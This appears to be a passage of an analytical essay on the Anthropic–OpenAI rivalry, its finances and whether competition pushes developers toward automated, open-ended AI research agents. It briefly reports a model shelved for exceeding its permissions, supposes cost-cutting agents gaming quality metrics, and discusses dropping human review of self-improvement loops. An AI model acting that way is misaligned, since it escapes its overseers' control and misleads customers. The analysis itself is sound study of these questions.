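Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out. Customers were by then paying for most of its research, whereas OpenAI depends on new funding. OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Investors therefore have more power to stop OpenAI's research than Anthropic's, even though the two programmes look similar.

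### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $55 billion to more than $900 billion, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because the figures count different things.

| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $55 billion | Minimum purchases, excluding equipment leases |
| End of June 2026 | About $266 billion | Minimum purchases, excluding equipment leases |
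| September 2026 | At least $518 billion | Expected infrastructure spending over a decade |
| 26 October 2026 | About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel |
| 26 October 2026 | $782–807 billion | Outside tally of all deals named in the prospectus, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| 2 November 2026 | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 |
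| 10 November 2026 | $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, through 2045 |

The first two amounts and the $782–807 billion tally come from Tom's Hardware. Observer cites Reuters for the $518 billion, and Mowshowitz cites the Wall Street Journal for the $450 billion. The last two rows come from Anthropic's November amendments. The $518 billion was a forecast for ten years and the $900.9 billion covers contracts that run for almost twenty, so the company's plans did not nearly double between September and November.

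About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments falls due before the end of 2030, though they run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments due by then total $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year on average, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, so the company can't meet these obligations from sales unless its revenue keeps growing.

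Most of the contracts are binding. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. But either side can end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A company with binding contracts can't easily decide in 2028 that its models are good enough and stop paying for chips. It could use all the chips to serve customers, however, so the contracts commit Anthropic to growth but not to research.

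The sellers' behaviour is harder to reconcile with a race purely for relative capability. Google and SpaceXAI build their own frontier models, and Google also owns a large stake in Anthropic. If a developer benefited only from its lead over its strongest rival, it would want to keep its chips away from that rival. Google may sell to Anthropic because it thinks Anthropic would otherwise buy from someone else. But SpaceXAI rents out data centres that it could use to improve its own models, which suggests that it prefers the rental income, at least for now.

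### Paying for research before there is a product

Research at a company with no customers is a clearer test of whether investors value capability apart from current revenue, because current sales can't justify the spending. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Investors valued the company at $5 billion within three months and at $32 billion in April 2025.

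Safe Superintelligence's investors weren't buying existing revenue, but they may not have been betting on a decisive lead either. They could also profit if a larger company bought the start-up for its staff, or if the start-up eventually sold an ordinary product. By then it had raised only about $3 billion, less than two months of OpenAI's research spending at the 2025 rate. Investors will fund a respected researcher without a product, but this case doesn't show that they would fund a frontier company's whole budget that way.

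Meta had the distribution that skeptics of the capability race consider decisive, but it still spent heavily to catch up on capability. In June 2025, two months after Llama 4's poor reception, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Altman said Meta was offering some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that such sums were for a few senior roles and weren't simply signing bonuses.

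When Meta and OpenAI bid for the same researcher, they raise the researcher's pay without adding to the total number of researchers, so in the short run this part of their rivalry is about relative position. Meta could justify the cost commercially if better models improved its advertising or kept people using its apps. But a company that believed its distribution was enough would not have needed to pay so much.

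### Sora and the researchers who left

OpenAI's decision to close Sora and free compute for a new model is less clearly a choice of research over products than it first appears, because video models can be expensive to develop. Epoch AI's estimates for training Sora Turbo, an early version, range from a tenth of the lowest estimate for GPT-4o to twice the highest.

But closing Sora also moved compute from entertainment to business customers, who pay more. OpenAI stopped competing on video capability while other companies were still trying to build the best video model. That decision would have been harder for a company that wanted to be first in everything than for one that wanted the best general model for business.

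Some researchers have complained that OpenAI favours products over research. Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher on its reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do at OpenAI. People who leave a company may be more dissatisfied with it than those who stay, and neither man's account shows how OpenAI divided its overall research budget.

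These departures are compatible with the closure of Sora if OpenAI puts its next flagship model first. That model needs compute that could otherwise go to side products like Sora, to safety work, or to research that might not produce results for years. A developer whose revenue depends on having a better model soon would cut side products as well as safety work and long-term research. A developer that mainly hoped for a decisive lead would have more reason to protect unusual long-term research, because it is unlikely to get far ahead of its rivals by copying their methods.

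### What investors are buying

Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, but the price later slipped back, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others can still claim. The opening price raised the second figure to about $2 trillion.

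Expected revenue alone could justify such a price. If investors pay 20 times a company's annual profit, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires $75 billion of profit, which is more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic would earn that much if it had annual revenue of $300 billion and kept a quarter of it as profit. This forecast is very optimistic, but it doesn't require Anthropic to get permanently ahead of its rivals.

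The same price could also include a bet on a decisive lead. Suppose an investor thinks Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion as a successful software company, and sees a 1% chance of a lasting lead that would add $50 trillion. That chance is worth $500 billion, so the total is the same $1.5 trillion. The share price alone doesn't show whether an investor is betting partly on such a lead or expects only strong sales.

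Before the sale, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an event. This suggests that they cared about revenue and costs, although stock markets were also falling sharply at the time. PitchBook based its favourable assessment on Anthropic keeping its customers and explicitly did not assume that Anthropic's benchmark lead would last. In Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, the fund manager Gavin Ezekowitz suggests that the market may be moving from "investment in compute at any cost" to valuing the results. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warns that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI could be short because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. Even investors who care only about revenue have to worry about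 rivals' research if customers might switch to whichever model is best.

Some of Anthropic's backers have another reason to invest because Anthropic is also their customer. Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD and three other companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and several of them supply its chips or computing capacity. These suppliers can profit from Anthropic's purchases even if a rival builds the better model.

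Broadcom's contract shows more clearly what it wants in return, because it penalizes Anthropic for missing certain revenue conditions. Anthropic may pay part of its lease costs by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The notes normally pay 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses the conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount.

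Public shareholders have much less influence over how Anthropic spends their money. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board, so investors who wanted less research and more profit could sell their shares but not outvote the founders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to slow training for as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The founders could also use their voting control to keep spending on a race that shareholders no longer wanted to fund, as long as the company's cash and sales could pay for it.

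## Whether the rivalry calls for research agents without a stopping point

The rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic creates demand for research agents whose goals have no stopping point only if premises 3 and 4 of the race argument also hold, however much the two companies spend to stay ahead of each other. Premise 3 is that a developer keeps its rank by automating AI research. Premise 4 is that automating research for this purpose requires agents with such goals. The companies publish figures that bear on premise 3, but their public statements seldom describe the goals they give their research agents, so the case for premise 4 depends largely on how a search for improvements produces gains.

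### How much research the companies have automated

OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a target and may slip. By Anthropic's published count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, and none of that work was fully autonomous. If that share measures time, the research programme would have run about a third faster had the work Claude led taken no time and everything else taken as long as before (1/0.74 = 1.35).

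The figures for code are much larger. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, and Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that it wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. Between July and September, the average engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If research had sped up by the same factor, a year's progress would take about eight days, and Claude Opus 5.5 would be more than seven years of progress ahead of Claude Opus 5, which came out two months earlier. The actual difference between the two models is far smaller, so the volume of code is a poor measure of progress in AI.

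On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might imminently reach the threshold that its Responsible Scaling Policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that Anthropic has not found that any current model has passed the threshold, though it is still evaluating the data. The company receives those data late and admits that it has sometimes been slow to notice faster progress, so it could cross the threshold some time before it knows.

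Anthropic made this statement in an amendment to its prospectus, a week after the first public version. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that changes between versions can reflect regulators' comments, new business developments or management's choices about what to disclose. The timing is therefore weak evidence that anything changed in Anthropic's research during that week.

### Does Anthropic expect to lose without automated research?

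Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a possible future stage in which agents become capable enough to build and train models. According to the post, agents can currently run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

Mowshowitz's reading goes further than the passages that news organisations have quoted. Anthropic tells investors that its internal use of Claude strengthens its leadership. But the passages on self-improvement in CBS News and in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* are about the dangers. Anthropic warns that models that build other models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard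 new models". It doesn't predict in either passage that it will lose without self-improving models.

The November amendment is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Mowshowitz's reading. In it, Anthropic says it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Infobae reports that the company is considering a policy change that would keep people in charge of the work. If Anthropic also believed it would lose without full automation, it would be telling investors to expect it either to lose or to risk unsafe automation. Mowshowitz's reading is more plausible if "closing the loop" means automating most of the research while people still direct it.

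Some outsiders agree with him about the motive. Jasmine Sun wrote in The New York Times that Anthropic would spend the money from its share sale on "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do", as quoted in The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*. That is also a journalist's interpretation, and Anthropic's own conditions for a pause are better evidence. In June 2026 it supported a halt to frontier development only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). A company that saw no competitive value in faster research would have less reason to set that condition, although Anthropic may also believe that no one would be safer if it stopped by itself.

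The race can push developers to use research agents even if automating research gives none of them a lasting lead. Suppose two developers each improve their models by 10 points a year, and automated research raises that to 15. If both automate, neither gains on the other. If only one does, it pulls ahead by 5 points every year. Each developer therefore has to automate or risk falling behind.

The companies' forecasts fit this pattern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target is also in 2028. If both companies' timelines hold, the leading companies will have similar research tools within months of each other.

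### What faster research would be worth

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the economic importance of automated research in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimate that research spending explains only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. They also argue that an AI system able to do everything a researcher does could do most other jobs too. On this view, a company that concentrates on research is pursuing smaller gains than those available from using AI throughout the economy.

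Anthropic describes its market in similar terms. According to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, compared with $2 trillion of annual spending by pharmaceutical companies and an outside estimate of $302 billion for cybersecurity. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the knowledge work it hopes to assist is worth more than 3,000 times what it spends on this compute in a year.

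This objection weakens premise 3 less than it seems to, because a developer can profit from automated research without selling it. If automation produces a better model a few months sooner, and accountants and lawyers then buy that model, the value arises outside research but goes to the company that automated first. Erdil and Barnett's argument would count strongly against premise 3 if those buyers already had all the capability they needed. Cabot Wealth finds the customer case studies in the prospectus impressive for software, cybersecurity and life sciences but disappointing elsewhere. Those other industries may need better models or the kind of installation work that Anthropic's consulting ventures provide.

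A more serious difficulty for premise 3 is that a better model may do little to speed up the research that produces its successor. Suppose automation at first makes a company's research 20% faster. The resulting models add a fraction *b* of that gain, the next models add *b* of the second gain, and so on. The total speed-up is 20%/(1 − *b*) if *b* is below 1. When feedback is weak, at *b* = 0.3, the total is 29%, which is useful but easy for a rival to match. At *b* = 0.9 it is 200%, and at *b* = 1 or more the speed-up grows without limit. The decisive lead that some people in the industry expect requires strong feedback, and neither the 26% nor the 45-fold increase in code measures *b*.

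*b* will probably be modest at first. Hindustan Times lists work that AI research depends on besides coding: theory, the engineering that turns small experiments into full-scale models, the search for new training data, and safety checks. AI systems may soon write all the code, but negotiating access to a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised may take them much longer. Experiments also need chips. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research computing in 2025, more than half of OpenAI's research budget, and faster programmers would not have reduced that bill.

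But forecasts of which tasks will resist automation have often been wrong. Designing new algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it. A company that is unsure about *b* may automate as much as it can, especially if it expects its rivals to do the same.

### Who sets the next target

The main reply to premise 4 is that a company that always wants more improvement can still give each agent a bounded task and raise the target afterwards. Even long and difficult jobs can have clear stopping points. The 1,000 Claude agents that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 30 hours, but their task ended when a computer could check every step.

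This defence depends on a person choosing the next target. Hindustan Times describes recursive self-improvement as a closed loop in which the first version of a model produces a better second version, which produces a third. The job of building each version could end when the model passes a fixed set of tests. But if each new model automatically starts work on its successor, the process as a whole has no end. The same is true if a supervising agent hands out bounded tasks and keeps raising the targets, because the company has then given that agent its own open-ended goal.

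Even a closed loop can have an outer limit. A company could let it run for three generations, or until it has used $1 billion of compute, and then require a person's approval to continue. Supporting Premise 4 therefore requires both the prediction that companies will automate the choice of targets and a reason why a company with such limits would fall behind one without them.

### What a stopping point costs

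A simple model of search shows how much a company gives up when its agents stop early. Suppose an agent tries changes to a training method one at a time and measures how much each improves the result. The gains follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so half of the changes make the result worse. The company can use only one of the changes, and it keeps the best.

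About 16% of trials yield a gain of at least 1. An agent that stops at the first such result averages about 6 trials and a gain of 1.5, because some results overshoot the target. Only 2.3% of trials yield a gain of at least 2, so an agent with that target averages about 44 trials and a gain of 2.4. The best of 100 trials averages a gain of 2.5.

The table also shows how often each rule would beat a rival that takes the best of 100 trials.

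| Rule | Average number of trials | Average gain | Chance of beating the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 6% |
| Stop at 2 | 44 | 2.4 | 39% |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Stop at 2.33 | 100 | 2.7 | 63% |

If buyers want a model that is good enough, the difference between a gain of 2.4 and a gain of 2.5 hardly matters. Suppose they need a gain of 2 and will pay nothing for more. The agent that stops at 2 always reaches it eventually, after 44 trials on average. The agent that runs exactly 100 trials uses more than twice as many and still falls short of 2 one time in ten.

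The same small difference becomes valuable if revenue depends on rank. When the better model wins a $100 million contract, moving from "stop at 2" to "best of 100" raises a company's expected revenue from about $39 million to $50 million. The extra 56 trials are worth running if each costs less than about $190,000. The rival can then respond by doubling its own trials to 200, which raises its average gain only from 2.5 to about 2.75 but increases its chance of winning from one half to two-thirds.

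This is the example's strongest support for premise 4, because each company has a reason to search longer whenever the other does. But that is a reason for larger budgets and higher targets, which are still stopping points. Under a "best of 100" rule, for example, the agent stops after 100 trials.

A well-chosen target even beats a fixed number of trials. The agent that stops once a trial reaches 2.33 uses 100 trials on average, as many as its rival, but wins 63% of the time. It stops early when it is lucky and uses the saved trials when it is unlucky. However, the number of trials it will need is unpredictable, and about 13% of the time it needs more than 200.

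An agent that counts the cost of searching will also stop without anyone setting a target. When the best result so far is 1, one more trial adds 0.083 on average. At 2 it adds 0.0085, and at 3 only about 0.0004. If a company values each unit of gain at $1 million, it should continue from 2 only when a trial costs less than $8,500, and from 3 only when a trial costs less than about $380. Cheaper trials raise the result at which the company should stop, but the search goes on forever only if trials are free.

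The assumption that gains don't add up favours long searches, but many software improvements do add up, such as speeding up two separate parts of a program. In that case, an agent that accepts every gain of at least 1 and then starts on the next part would collect about 16 gains in 100 trials, totalling about 24. Waiting for gains of at least 2 would yield a total of only about 5. A company in a close race would then prefer agents that finish small jobs quickly and move on. The search for a single best design, such as the overall structure of a model, is closer to the original example.

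### When raising the target fails

In this model, starting with a low target and raising it later doesn't require more trials. An agent that stops at 1, receives a new target of 2 and continues needs the same 44 trials on average as one that aimed for 2 from the start. The company loses only the time the agent spends waiting for the new target, but that loss can become large in three situations.

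A fixed target is hard to choose when nobody knows what is attainable. Managers who don't know the distribution might set a target of 4, which takes almost 32,000 trials on average, or a target of 1, which the agent reaches almost immediately. They can avoid guessing by telling the agent to beat the best result so far and then report. An agent sets a new record only about five times in 100 trials, and between seven and eight times in 1,000, so this rule requires few decisions. It works less well if the valuable discovery is something nobody thought to measure. An agent looking for a faster training program may stop at its target without following up a result that would have produced a better model.

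Supervision can also be slow compared with the agents' work. Suppose a researcher needs eight working hours to check each new record and approve the next step, so five reviews take about 40 hours. If each trial takes an hour, the reviews lengthen a 100-hour search by about 40%. If agents get ten times faster, the same search takes 10 hours without the reviews and about 50 with them. As agents get faster, a company can therefore save a larger share of the total time by removing human review.

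Saving that time matters more when rivals move fast. Forty working hours is about a week, and the median lead on Epoch AI's index lasted about seven weeks. In one round of searching, a company that waits a week for reviews could lose a seventh of such a lead to a rival that doesn't wait. It could reduce the loss by running several searches at once, or by letting the agent continue while people check its earlier findings.

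All three problems give a company reason to remove fixed targets and frequent reviews, but little reason to remove limits on time and money. A time limit is quick to set and does not require knowing what is attainable. Competition also creates deadlines. If a company expects a rival to launch in six weeks, it wants the best model it can have by then, and a better method that its agent finds in week seven comes too late.

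Competition could still weaken these limits. If a company automatically renews an agent's budget every time it runs out, the budget doesn't actually stop the agent. Anthropic has already loosened its commitment to pause for safety when it lacks a significant lead, so its present intention to keep people in charge of model development might also change under pressure. However, Anthropic has a selfish reason to keep checking for the flaws it warns investors about. If a fault passes unnoticed through several generations of models, the company may have to discard all of them and lose far more than the week it saved by skipping checks.

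### Cheaper inference has no sufficiency level

The problem of unbounded agents can arise even if the companies compete on products and revenue. A developer can stop improving a model's capability once it is good enough for its customers, but those customers would still prefer to pay less at any price above zero. "Make inference as cheap as possible" is therefore a natural goal even for a company that has no interest in having the best model.

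Cost competition can also depend on rank. Suppose two companies sell equally good models, and serving a million tokens costs one of them $1.00 and the other $0.99. The cheaper company can charge just under $1.00, take every customer and earn almost a cent per million tokens, while its rival earns nothing. If the rival then cuts its cost to $0.98, their positions reverse. This is Bertrand competition with unequal costs, in which a company can lose all its customers at any level of cost if its rival's cost is lower.

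Anthropic warns investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Narrower differences would make competing on capability less profitable and competing on cost more important. TechCentral.ie also says that Morningstar's figure of a 97% fall in token prices is for the same amount of text at the same level of performance. By that measure, the price of existing capability has not yet stopped falling.

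Savings on a fixed amount of work can never exceed the original bill. Halving a company's serving costs saves half of that bill, halving them again saves a quarter, and the next halving saves an eighth. Eventually, finding further savings costs more than it saves. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. A 1% cut would have saved about $24 million, but after costs had fallen by 97%, another 1% cut would save less than $1 million.

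Growing use removes this limit. If usage doubles every time the cost halves, the bill stays the same and each further 1% cut in cost is again worth $24 million. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told TechCentral.ie that total spending on AI would hold up even if prices fell by 90%, provided customers keep increasing their use at the current rate. Customers would have to use ten times as much to keep spending level after such a cut. New demand can therefore keep a company looking for lower costs, just as buyers with harder tasks can keep it looking for more capability.

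Cost-cutting may even suit unbounded agents better than the search for capability does. A computer can measure the time and energy an answer takes without human input, so an agent can run thousands of trials with little supervision. Quality is harder to measure, so an agent told only to cut costs could succeed by giving shorter answers or skipping checks, and customers might notice before the company did. The company would need to set a minimum standard for quality, but the goal would still be open-ended if the agent had to cut costs as far as that standard allowed.

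The reply to premise 4 applies here too. A company can ask an agent to cut serving costs by 10%, check that the answers are as good as before, and then ask for another 10%. Savings on different parts of the system often add up, so the company would lose little by working in steps. If the race on capability creates demand for unbounded agents, the race on cost probably does too, but a company can meet either demand with bounded agents.

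### Do customers want agents that stop?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and he attributes part of the company's commercial success to this, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He was praising his own product, so his claim needs support from evidence of what businesses use.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and examined 20 cases in depth. Of the agents in use, 68% carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge their results. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge. These businesses had chosen agents with tight limits, though perhaps only because longer runs failed too often. The survey predates the models of 2026, which can work for many hours, so the typical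 number of steps has probably risen.

More recent evidence suggests that customers want longer runs but not unlimited ones. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it exceeded its permissions, even though it was less inclined to stop too early. Businesses have begun to limit how much their engineers spend on tokens, which limits how long their agents can run, whatever the agents' goals. They do this because the costs add up quickly. If 100 agents each write 200,000 tokens an hour at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, they cost $800 an hour. Running them nonstop for a week would cost about $134,000, not counting the text they read.

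The seller's interest is less clear, because a company that charges by the token earns more when an agent keeps working, at least until the customer notices the cost. Competition should limit this incentive, since buyers who compare the cost of a finished task will move to agents that stop when further work isn't worthwhile. Customers who can't judge whether it is worthwhile, such as small businesses without programmers, are less protected.

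Outsiders don't buy the agents that AI companies use for their own research, so customers' preferences affect those agents only indirectly. A company could sell agents that report after every job and run very different ones internally. Some habits may carry over if both are trained from the same model, since a model that reliably respects limits for customers is likely to respect them for researchers too. But the company can change those limits in its instructions without retraining the model.

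A developer has its own reason to stop its research agents, because they use compute it could sell. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that compute moved from research to serving customers could have earned more than twice its cost. An agent that used $10 million of compute on a search with little left to find could therefore have cost the company more than $20 million in sales. A company that expects to gain a decisive lead may accept such losses for a long time, but it would still have to choose between that agent and other experiments that need the same chips.
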